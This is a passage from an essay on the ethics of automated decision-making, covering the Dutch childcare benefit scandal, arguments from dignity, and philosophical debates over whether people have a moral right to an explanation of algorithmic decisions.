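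If the office had explained its model fully from the start, parents and journalists could have objected to the nationality input years earlier, and caseworkers could have discounted scores that depended on it. That would have mattered greatly to applicants without Dutch nationality. But the mother in the example would still have owed 9,000 euros, and the office would still have stopped payments to the 232 families. These parents needed a different law, and officials who told them what was missing and read their replies.

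Narayanan (2026) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that discrimination is too narrow a focus for studying the harms of automated decisions, and that researchers have to examine the organisations and politics around a system. The scandal supports this argument, because removing nationality from the model would have made the choice of families fairer, but the chosen families would have been treated just as cruelly.

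### The argument from dignity

Dignity here means the worth that every person has simply by being a person. An argument from dignity against some automated decisions might go as follows. A person can act for reasons and explain what she has done. Respecting her dignity means letting this ability make a difference when others decide something important about her. If a system only predicts her behaviour from a list of features, this ability cannot affect the decision, so the system wrongs her even if its prediction is correct.

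Religious thinkers give dignity a different foundation. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), is about protecting the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. He writes that every generation has the task of shaping an era in which "the dignity of every person is safeguarded", and warns that each era also risks creating an inhumane and more unjust world. The encyclical places equal dignity within Catholic social teaching, which regards the human person as an image of God. This dignity does not depend on usefulness or on whether a person feels respected, so the workers who accepted a 40% pay cut from an AI manager might have suffered an affront to their dignity without noticing. Someone who does not share the pope's faith can reach the same conclusion from the secular argument.

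Critics can reply that the secular argument also applies to practices that seem acceptable. A speed camera gives drivers no chance to explain themselves before it takes a picture, and few people think it violates their dignity. Defenders can answer that drivers may explain themselves afterwards, before anyone makes them pay. This seems right, but it means the argument is about whether the organisation as a whole gives people a chance to explain themselves, and an organisation that uses a model can still do that.

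On this argument, opacity is a secondary problem, because a published formula with no appeal violates dignity as much as a secret one does. But opacity makes the wrong harder to correct. If nobody knows the grounds for the decision, an official who listens to the applicant cannot weigh her reasons against them.

### Human bureaucracies and the protection of rules

Defenders of automation point out that offices dehumanised people long before they had algorithms. Haslam's examples include medicine that neglects the patient's experience in favour of efficiency and standard procedures, and school testing that treats students as passive. Dutch officials could black out a file without a computer, and under Robodebt a simple averaging rule caused the harm. A human decision-maker can also be as opaque as any model, because people often cannot or will not say what influenced them.

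Rules can even protect people from being treated as less than human. When people are likened to animals in the way Haslam describes, the cause is usually hostility towards their group, and a rule that ignores group membership leaves an official less room to act on that hostility. For someone who expects contempt from an official, a machine that feels nothing towards them may be an improvement. The University of New Hampshire (2025) reports research by Cha in which employees who thought a supervisor might be biased tended to trust evaluation by AI more, while those who expected bias in their favour slightly preferred a human. Employees were also more likely to consider leaving after a biased negative review from a human than after one from AI.

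However, people's trust in machines may be misplaced. HKUST (2026) reports research suggesting that people may accept bad news more readily from AI and notice its bias less. The Dutch model counted nationality against people without any official having to be hostile to foreigners. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi, 2026) found that members of legally protected groups reacted more negatively to algorithms that seemed to sort people into social categories as humans do. Members of these groups would need to know what a rule takes into account before they could rely on it for protection, so transparency matters here even if it cannot remove the other complaints.

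A rule that stops officials from considering a claimant's nationality can make her treatment fairer, but if it also stops them from considering her illness, they will treat her worse. Organisations can partly avoid this by fixing which facts may never count and letting staff consider others, as long as they record their reasons. *How Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration Shifts Citizens’ Expectations* reports survey experiments in Norway in which people tended to care less about officials' technical expertise when those officials used AI, and sometimes wanted officials more like themselves. If software takes over the calculations, an agency might use the time saved to let staff talk to people.

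Some improvements concern the forms and letters around a decision rather than the decision itself. Ranchordas (2022) argues that digital government needs empathy, meaning that it should recognise citizens' different skills and needs, and that this requires redesigning even ordinary things such as pre-filled forms. Kersing (2026), in *The Digital Welfare State*, similarly wants the experience of benefit recipients to inform the design of digital welfare systems. For example, Dutch parents could have told the designers of the childcare benefit that a letter asking for "missing documents" must say which documents are missing.

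## Whether people have a moral right to an explanation

European law gives many people a right to an explanation of an automated decision, while American law gives one mainly to people whom lenders turn down. In a state without such a law, an employer whose software rejects an applicant without giving a reason wrongs her only if people also have a moral right to an explanation. A moral right would also give legislators a strong reason to change the law.

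Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, points out that people have a moral right to an explanation only if its benefit is great enough to justify the burden on whoever has to provide it.

### Vredenburgh's argument

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may choose to do. Such a limit has to protect an important and widespread interest from a real threat, and do so better than the alternatives. It must also cost no more than everyone involved could reasonably accept. The argument has four premises:

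1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy.
2. Opacity threatens this interest in hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid.
3. Explanations of two kinds, causal and normative, are necessary to protect it.
4. The cost of providing these explanations is tolerable.

Informed self-advocacy means being able to influence an organisation's rules, plan one's conduct around them, and hold the organisation to account when it applies them wrongly. A loan applicant might tell a regulator that payments missed during an illness should not count, pay off a debt before she applies, or dispute a missed payment in her file that was someone else's. Vredenburgh contrasts this with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*. The authorities arrest and eventually execute him without telling him the charge, so he can neither obey the rules he is accused of breaking nor answer the accusation.

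To support the first premise, Vredenburgh has to show that people have good reason to care about these abilities, not only about getting the right result. One reason is that people often know their own interests best. Another is that it makes little sense to spend years qualifying for something if you cannot correct a mistake at the end.

The interest is weighty only where some people have authority over others who cannot avoid it. An institution may be unavoidable because it can coerce people, as a court can, or because it distributes something they need, such as credit. A film recommendation service does neither. Lenders are a harder case because an applicant can try another one, but if every lender buys the same credit score, she cannot avoid that score by switching lenders. Vredenburgh accepts that a detailed explanation matters less when lenders use a variety of criteria.

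The second premise requires opacity to be a real obstacle. The Washington, D.C., school system used a complex, proprietary model called IMPACT to identify poor teachers for dismissal, and teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. In Indiana, an automated welfare system turned people down for "failure to cooperate", and they could no longer call a caseworker to ask which signature or document was missing.

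In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) object that defenders of the right demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar decisions in social and scientific policy. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks a decision needs explaining merely because a computer made it. It mostly doesn't apply to Vredenburgh's argument, which covers any opaque institution, including an office that uses paper files. But covering every such institution makes the right much broader and more burdensome to uphold.

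### Whether explanations are necessary

Vredenburgh asks for two kinds of explanation. One kind, a normative explanation, states the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, so it is a form of justification. The simple lender could write, "We take off 10 points for each missed payment because borrowers who had missed payments defaulted more often." An applicant needs this explanation to object to the rule or to its use in her case.

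A causal explanation tells people what they can do to meet a decision rule. It describes what generally works, not how the computer reached one particular decision. For example, a lender might say that people who pay off other debts first are more likely to repay a new loan, and that its rule favors applicants who do this.

The third premise holds only if nothing less than an explanation is enough. Vredenburgh's main evidence is the case of Kyle Behm, who learned from a friend that he had scored badly on a personality test. He could act on this partly because his father was a retired lawyer. Most people who learned the same thing but had no lawyer in the family would probably not have complained. Similarly, an applicant may learn that an employer rejected her over her credit score without knowing that employers use such scores as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this use is doubtful.

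Karlan and Kugelberg attack this premise most directly. They consider a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, one based on the idea that public power needs a justification citizens can accept, and one to a higher-level explanation of a whole system. They argue that each is unnecessary, impossible to obtain or not the best way to get what people want. For instance, a new decision by another official might help a refused applicant more than an explanation of the first.

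Some critics of a right to explanation concede that an unjustified decision can sometimes be detected only through an explanation, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. Suppose a lender refuses 20,000 people a year, and 1% of the refusals, or 200, contain a mistake that only the applicant could spot, and only with an explanation. If a program produces the explanations for 5 euros each, the lender pays 100,000 euros a year, or 500 euros per mistake, provided everyone spots theirs. If a member of staff spends an hour on each explanation, at 40 euros an hour, the cost is 4,000 euros per mistake. Five hundred euros seems tolerable for correcting a wrongly refused loan, while 4,000 may be too much for a loan but acceptable for a benefit that someone lives on.

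The rarity of these cases weakens the argument for a right to an explanation but does not refute it. The lender also cannot save money by writing only to the 200, because nobody knows who they are until those people have read their explanations.

### Taylor's objection that machines have no reasons

The third premise also fails if nobody can provide the explanations. For Taylor, an explanation identifies facts that made a difference to the decision, at the level of detail the person needs. If a bank tells a mortgage applicant that her short loan history made the difference, she may still want to know why. Loan history might be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it might count only because rich people tend to have more of it, which would be much less fair.

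Taylor argues that people who ask such questions want reasons, meaning what motivated the decision, and that an automated system has none. Asking the system for reasons is like asking a cloud why it rained on you. Even a simpler explanation, one that gives the facts that made a difference to the decision, may be unavailable for very complex models. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. On this view, consistently favouring the rich is enough to condemn a system, however it works internally.

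But the applicant can put her question to the bank instead of the model. The people who approved the model can say whether they checked that loan history was not just a proxy for wealth. If they never checked, she should be able to find that out. Taylor replies that organisations often keep such reasons secret. But a right to explanation could end this secrecy, so the secrecy hardly shows that there is no such right.

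Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that an explanation requires the reasons that actually motivated a decision, which AI systems cannot provide, whereas a justification requires only reasons that count in favour of it. On their view, people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. This supports Taylor's doubts about explaining the system, though it also suggests that Vredenburgh's normative explanations are possible. But such reasons, like all justifications written after the decision, may hide its real cause.

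Outcomes are a good way to assess discrimination, because discrimination shows up across many cases. They are less helpful to one person, since an audit of overall results won't reveal that a stranger's missed payment was recorded in her file by mistake. Taylor acknowledges that a developed proposal would have to show how information about outcomes can protect individual autonomy.

### Choosing someone for a new kind of job

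The fourth premise requires the drawbacks of giving explanations to be tolerable, and one drawback may be worse decisions. Cordasco and Véliz argued in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026 that explanations serve self-advocacy only if they are reliable (they track the truth) and verifiable (someone else can check them). They argue that these two qualities conflict with accuracy when people have to discover what makes a decision good and cannot specify it in advance.

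A hypothetical hospital is hiring its first supervisor of AI systems on the wards. Because the job is new, the panel doesn't know what to look for. In her interview, a former nurse describes a way the software could fail that none of the panel had thought of. They realise that such foresight matters more than the programming skills in the advert, and hire her. The panel could explain the decision to a rejected programmer in several ways. The table gives invented figures for how many such hires would turn out well.

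| How the panel decides and what it says | Is it the real reason? | Can the programmer check it? | Good hires in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open judgement: "She foresaw problems that we had missed" | Yes | No | 70 |
| Open judgement: "She has more experience on wards" | No | Yes | 70 |
| Points for qualifications, fixed in advance | Yes | Yes | 60 |

Only the points system gives him an explanation that is both true and checkable, but it loses ten good hires in every hundred. Cordasco and Véliz find a similar trade-off in AI systems. A model might detect patterns among successful supervisors that no panel would have listed, and restricting the model to a published list would exclude those patterns.

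The size of the loss matters, and the ten in the table is only an assumption. Research on hiring for ordinary jobs has generally found that interviews with fixed questions and scoring predict performance better than free conversation. A panel that trusts its own judgement may therefore be less accurate as well as harder to check. The trade-off should also shrink as the hospital makes more appointments and learns what the job requires.

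Many important decisions don't require discovering what predicts an outcome. The law already sets out who qualifies for a benefit, so an agency loses nothing by applying those criteria and explaining how it did so. A lender knows that it wants to be repaid but has to discover what predicts repayment. Even so, simple models often do about as well as complex ones on tables of financial data.

Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to an explanation. They say that when an organisation does owe a detailed explanation, the duty rests on legality, fairness or trust. On this view, a benefits agency would owe an explanation because it must show that it followed the law. The hospital might owe the programmer one if it had promised to judge candidates by the job advert.

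In practice this may not be far from Vredenburgh's position, which leaves open how far the right extends to the labour market. Vredenburgh also cites American discrimination law, which requires employers to justify a hiring process when there is statistical evidence against it. A common warning sign is a group whose success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. If a company hires 50% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the ratio is 60%, which is low enough to call for an explanation.

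### Who pays for the explanations

Explanations also cost money, and Vredenburgh considers a dilemma this raises. A short, general explanation is cheap but may not help the person who receives it. An explanation written for her would help more, but the organisation would have to collect a lot of information about her and employ people to write it.

In response, Vredenburgh would require only a high-level description of the rules and give people free access to experts who can explain it and argue on their behalf. General information can be enough. Once campaigners had publicised how Robodebt calculated income, recipients could correct mistakes without knowing the details of their own assessment. An expert who sees many cases can also notice a pattern, such as several people with the same illness failing the same personality test.

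Laws on credit and dismissal already require reasons, which is good evidence that employers and lenders can afford to give them, but weaker evidence that providing human experts would be affordable. Advising everyone whom a large lender refuses would take many staff, and Vredenburgh does not estimate the cost. But under the proposal, human experts would mainly handle decisions that can harm people, and AI systems could answer questions about benefits such as jobs, though those systems would also need testing.

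Taylor thinks a serious right to an explanation would require an overhaul of banking, medicine, policing and much else, because people such as bank managers have never been expected to be this open. Vredenburgh limits the burden according to the stakes, and requires no explanation for low-stakes decisions. If a decision can seriously harm people or deny them something they are entitled to, an organisation may not use a system so opaque that they cannot learn how to comply with its rules. For other important benefits, a rougher explanation may be enough, provided everyone competing for them is about equally well informed.

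Medicine is a difficult case for this scheme. London (2019), as summarised by Buijsman, points out that doctors often use effective treatments without knowing why they work. A hospital that chose a less accurate diagnostic system because it was easier to explain would leave some patients undiagnosed. Most patients would presumably prefer a correct diagnosis, so they could reasonably reject a right to an explanation that forced hospitals to give up much accuracy.

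### The defence from outcomes

Buijsman answers critics such as London by appealing to outcomes, as they do. Outcomes depend on the accuracy of the final decision, and the people who make that decision may ignore a system's good advice or follow its bad advice. In an experiment by Spatola (2024), people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on it more, and they kept relying on it when its accuracy fell.

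Explanations can also improve outcomes over time, because an organisation can correct faulty reasoning only if someone can find it. But Buijsman admits that current explanation methods often fail to improve decisions. If an opaque system still leads to better results, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

An organisation can sometimes avoid the choice. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose AI system scores claims and automatically pays those with high scores. Employees examine the rest without help from the system. Anyone whose claim is rejected can therefore get an explanation from the employee who rejected it, and people whose claims are paid rarely ask why. A lender could do the same by letting software approve loans but not refuse them.

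This gives organisations a good reason to make their decisions explainable, but it is a weaker basis for a right, because a person's claim to an explanation would depend on whether explaining improves results overall.

### The defence from informed consent

Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, start from the consent people give when they hand over their data. Consent normally has to be informed. A surgeon can describe an operation beforehand, but a company using machine learning often cannot say in advance what its system will infer from someone's data or how it will use the result. They argue that such consent is incomplete unless the company gives people grounds to trust it, which requires being ready to explain itself afterwards.

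They argue that someone whom a company has harmed or wronged has a right to a remedial explanation, so that she knows what went wrong and who must put it right. They also argue that everyone whose data the company uses has a right to an updating explanation, so that they can decide whether to go on trusting it. They compare these people to a patient who agreed to let a surgeon remove some tissue and should later have a say in whether researchers use it.

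In 2019 Jamie Heinemeier Hansson received an Apple Card credit limit one twentieth of her husband's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm. New York's financial regulator later found no unlawful discrimination by the card's issuer, but she could not have known that at the time. If only people who had been wronged could demand an explanation, she would have had to prove a wrong before she could find out whether there was one.

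This argument rests on trust, so Cordasco and Véliz's objection to self-advocacy may not defeat it. But it is weakest where people most need protection. Kim and Routledge accept that the right loses much of its basis when an organisation does not need people's consent, and courts and tax offices usually don't. They also say that a willingness to explain helps to assure people in a unique way, but admit that it may not be the only evidence of trustworthiness. An independent audit might reassure many customers just as well.

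### Explanations in court

Courts do not ask for people's consent or let them opt out. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) ask what a litigant should learn about an AI system that assists the judge. They compare four theories of fair procedure, which give different reasons for letting litigants contest the system's output.

| Theory | Why litigants should be able to contest | Must the explanation be faithful? |
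|---|---|---|
| Law and economics | To keep the combined cost of errors and procedures low | Only if the benefit exceeds the cost |
| Dworkin's theory of rights | Each litigant has a right to the correct result | Yes, unless it makes verdicts less accurate |
| Dignity | Litigants are rational people who should take part | Not fully, if the judge gives reasons they can debate |
| Relational justice | Courts should hear litigants and treat them as equals | Not necessarily |

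The last two theories can support a right to an explanation even when the explanation would not change the verdict, so an objection based on accuracy does not defeat them. But troublingly, they also seem to permit a court to give a litigant a clear and respectful explanation that is false, and she might leave feeling that the judge had listened to her.

Metikoš and van Domselaar therefore combine the relational theory with a demand that litigants be able to contest decisions effectively. They want explanations to be faithful and specific to the case, and they want courts to help litigants who lack the money, time or knowledge to use them. They would accept a somewhat less accurate AI system to achieve this, partly because a litigant who understands the system may correct mistakes that the judge would miss.

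The case for a right to an explanation is probably strongest for court judgments. They already have to rest on reasons, so Cordasco and Véliz's ground of legality applies as well. The argument is harder to extend to a private employer, who has no general duty to give a rejected applicant a hearing.

### How well people know their own reasons

Zerilli and colleagues (2019), whose argument Metikoš and van Domselaar discuss, say that it is a double standard to demand fuller explanations from machines than from human judges. A judge's mood or upbringing may influence a verdict without appearing in the written reasons, and litigants contest those reasons rather than the judge's psychology. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that an approximate explanation, made without examining the model's inner workings, can be good enough.

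Psychologists have found that people can sincerely give badly wrong explanations of their own choices, which is known as confabulation. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked.

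Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. In some trials the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, then asked people to explain why they had chosen the face in front of them. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, many gave reasons for a choice they had not made, sometimes citing features that appeared only in the face they had rejected.

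Similar things happen in hiring, which is more like deciding a case than choosing stockings is. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) had people assess applicants for the job of police chief. They tended to say education was more important for the job when the male applicant was well educated than when he had street experience instead. A rejected woman could have received a sensible reason in either case. The bias disappeared when people committed to criteria before learning the applicants' sex.

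These experiments support the claim that the reasons people give are unreliable, but they do not show that we should hold machines to the same low standard. False reasons from officials are a problem to solve, and the police chief experiment suggests a way to reduce them.

There are also practical reasons to ask more of a machine than of a person, and doing so isn't a double standard where explanations are easier to provide and prevent more harm. An examiner can run the same application through a model a thousand times, changing one detail each time, which is impossible with a judge who remembers the case. A hidden fault in a widely used model also affects far more people than one judge's bad mood. Vredenburgh likewise thinks the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, because explaining algorithms can take fewer resources.

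### The same right against people and machines

Jongepier and Keymolen reject the double standard in a different way, by applying the right to both human and automated decisions. They point out that no decision is made entirely by a machine, since people choose the data, set the thresholds and decide to use the system. If an overworked doctor tells a patient by phone that she needs heart surgery and then hangs up, the patient has as much reason to complain as if a computer had sent the message.

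On one account, the right to an explanation protects deliberative agency, which is a person's ability to form plans and act on them for her own reasons. This ability requires some knowledge, and a person is owed an explanation when the knowledge she lacks matters to her central plans and someone else has it or is responsible for providing it. She usually needs a reason she can assess, such as why surgery would be better than medication. A description of what happened in the doctor's brain, or in the software, would not help her decide.

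This is why human explanations can be useful even when they are confabulated. The patient can assess the case for surgery, and show it to another doctor, even if the first doctor is wrong about what prompted the recommendation. A rejected job applicant has less reason to be reassured, because whether the employer wronged her may depend on what actually caused the rejection, and neither a recruiter nor a language model is a reliable source on that. The same right can therefore require different things, such as criteria written in advance for the recruiter and repeated tests for the model.

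The account may also cover too many cases. Someone whose partner leaves her has to rebuild her plans, and the partner knows the reasons, so both conditions seem to hold. Many people would say the partner ought to explain, but fewer would say she has a right to an explanation. Vredenburgh excludes such cases by limiting the right to hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid. Jongepier and Keymolen could add a similar limit and still treat people and machines equally.
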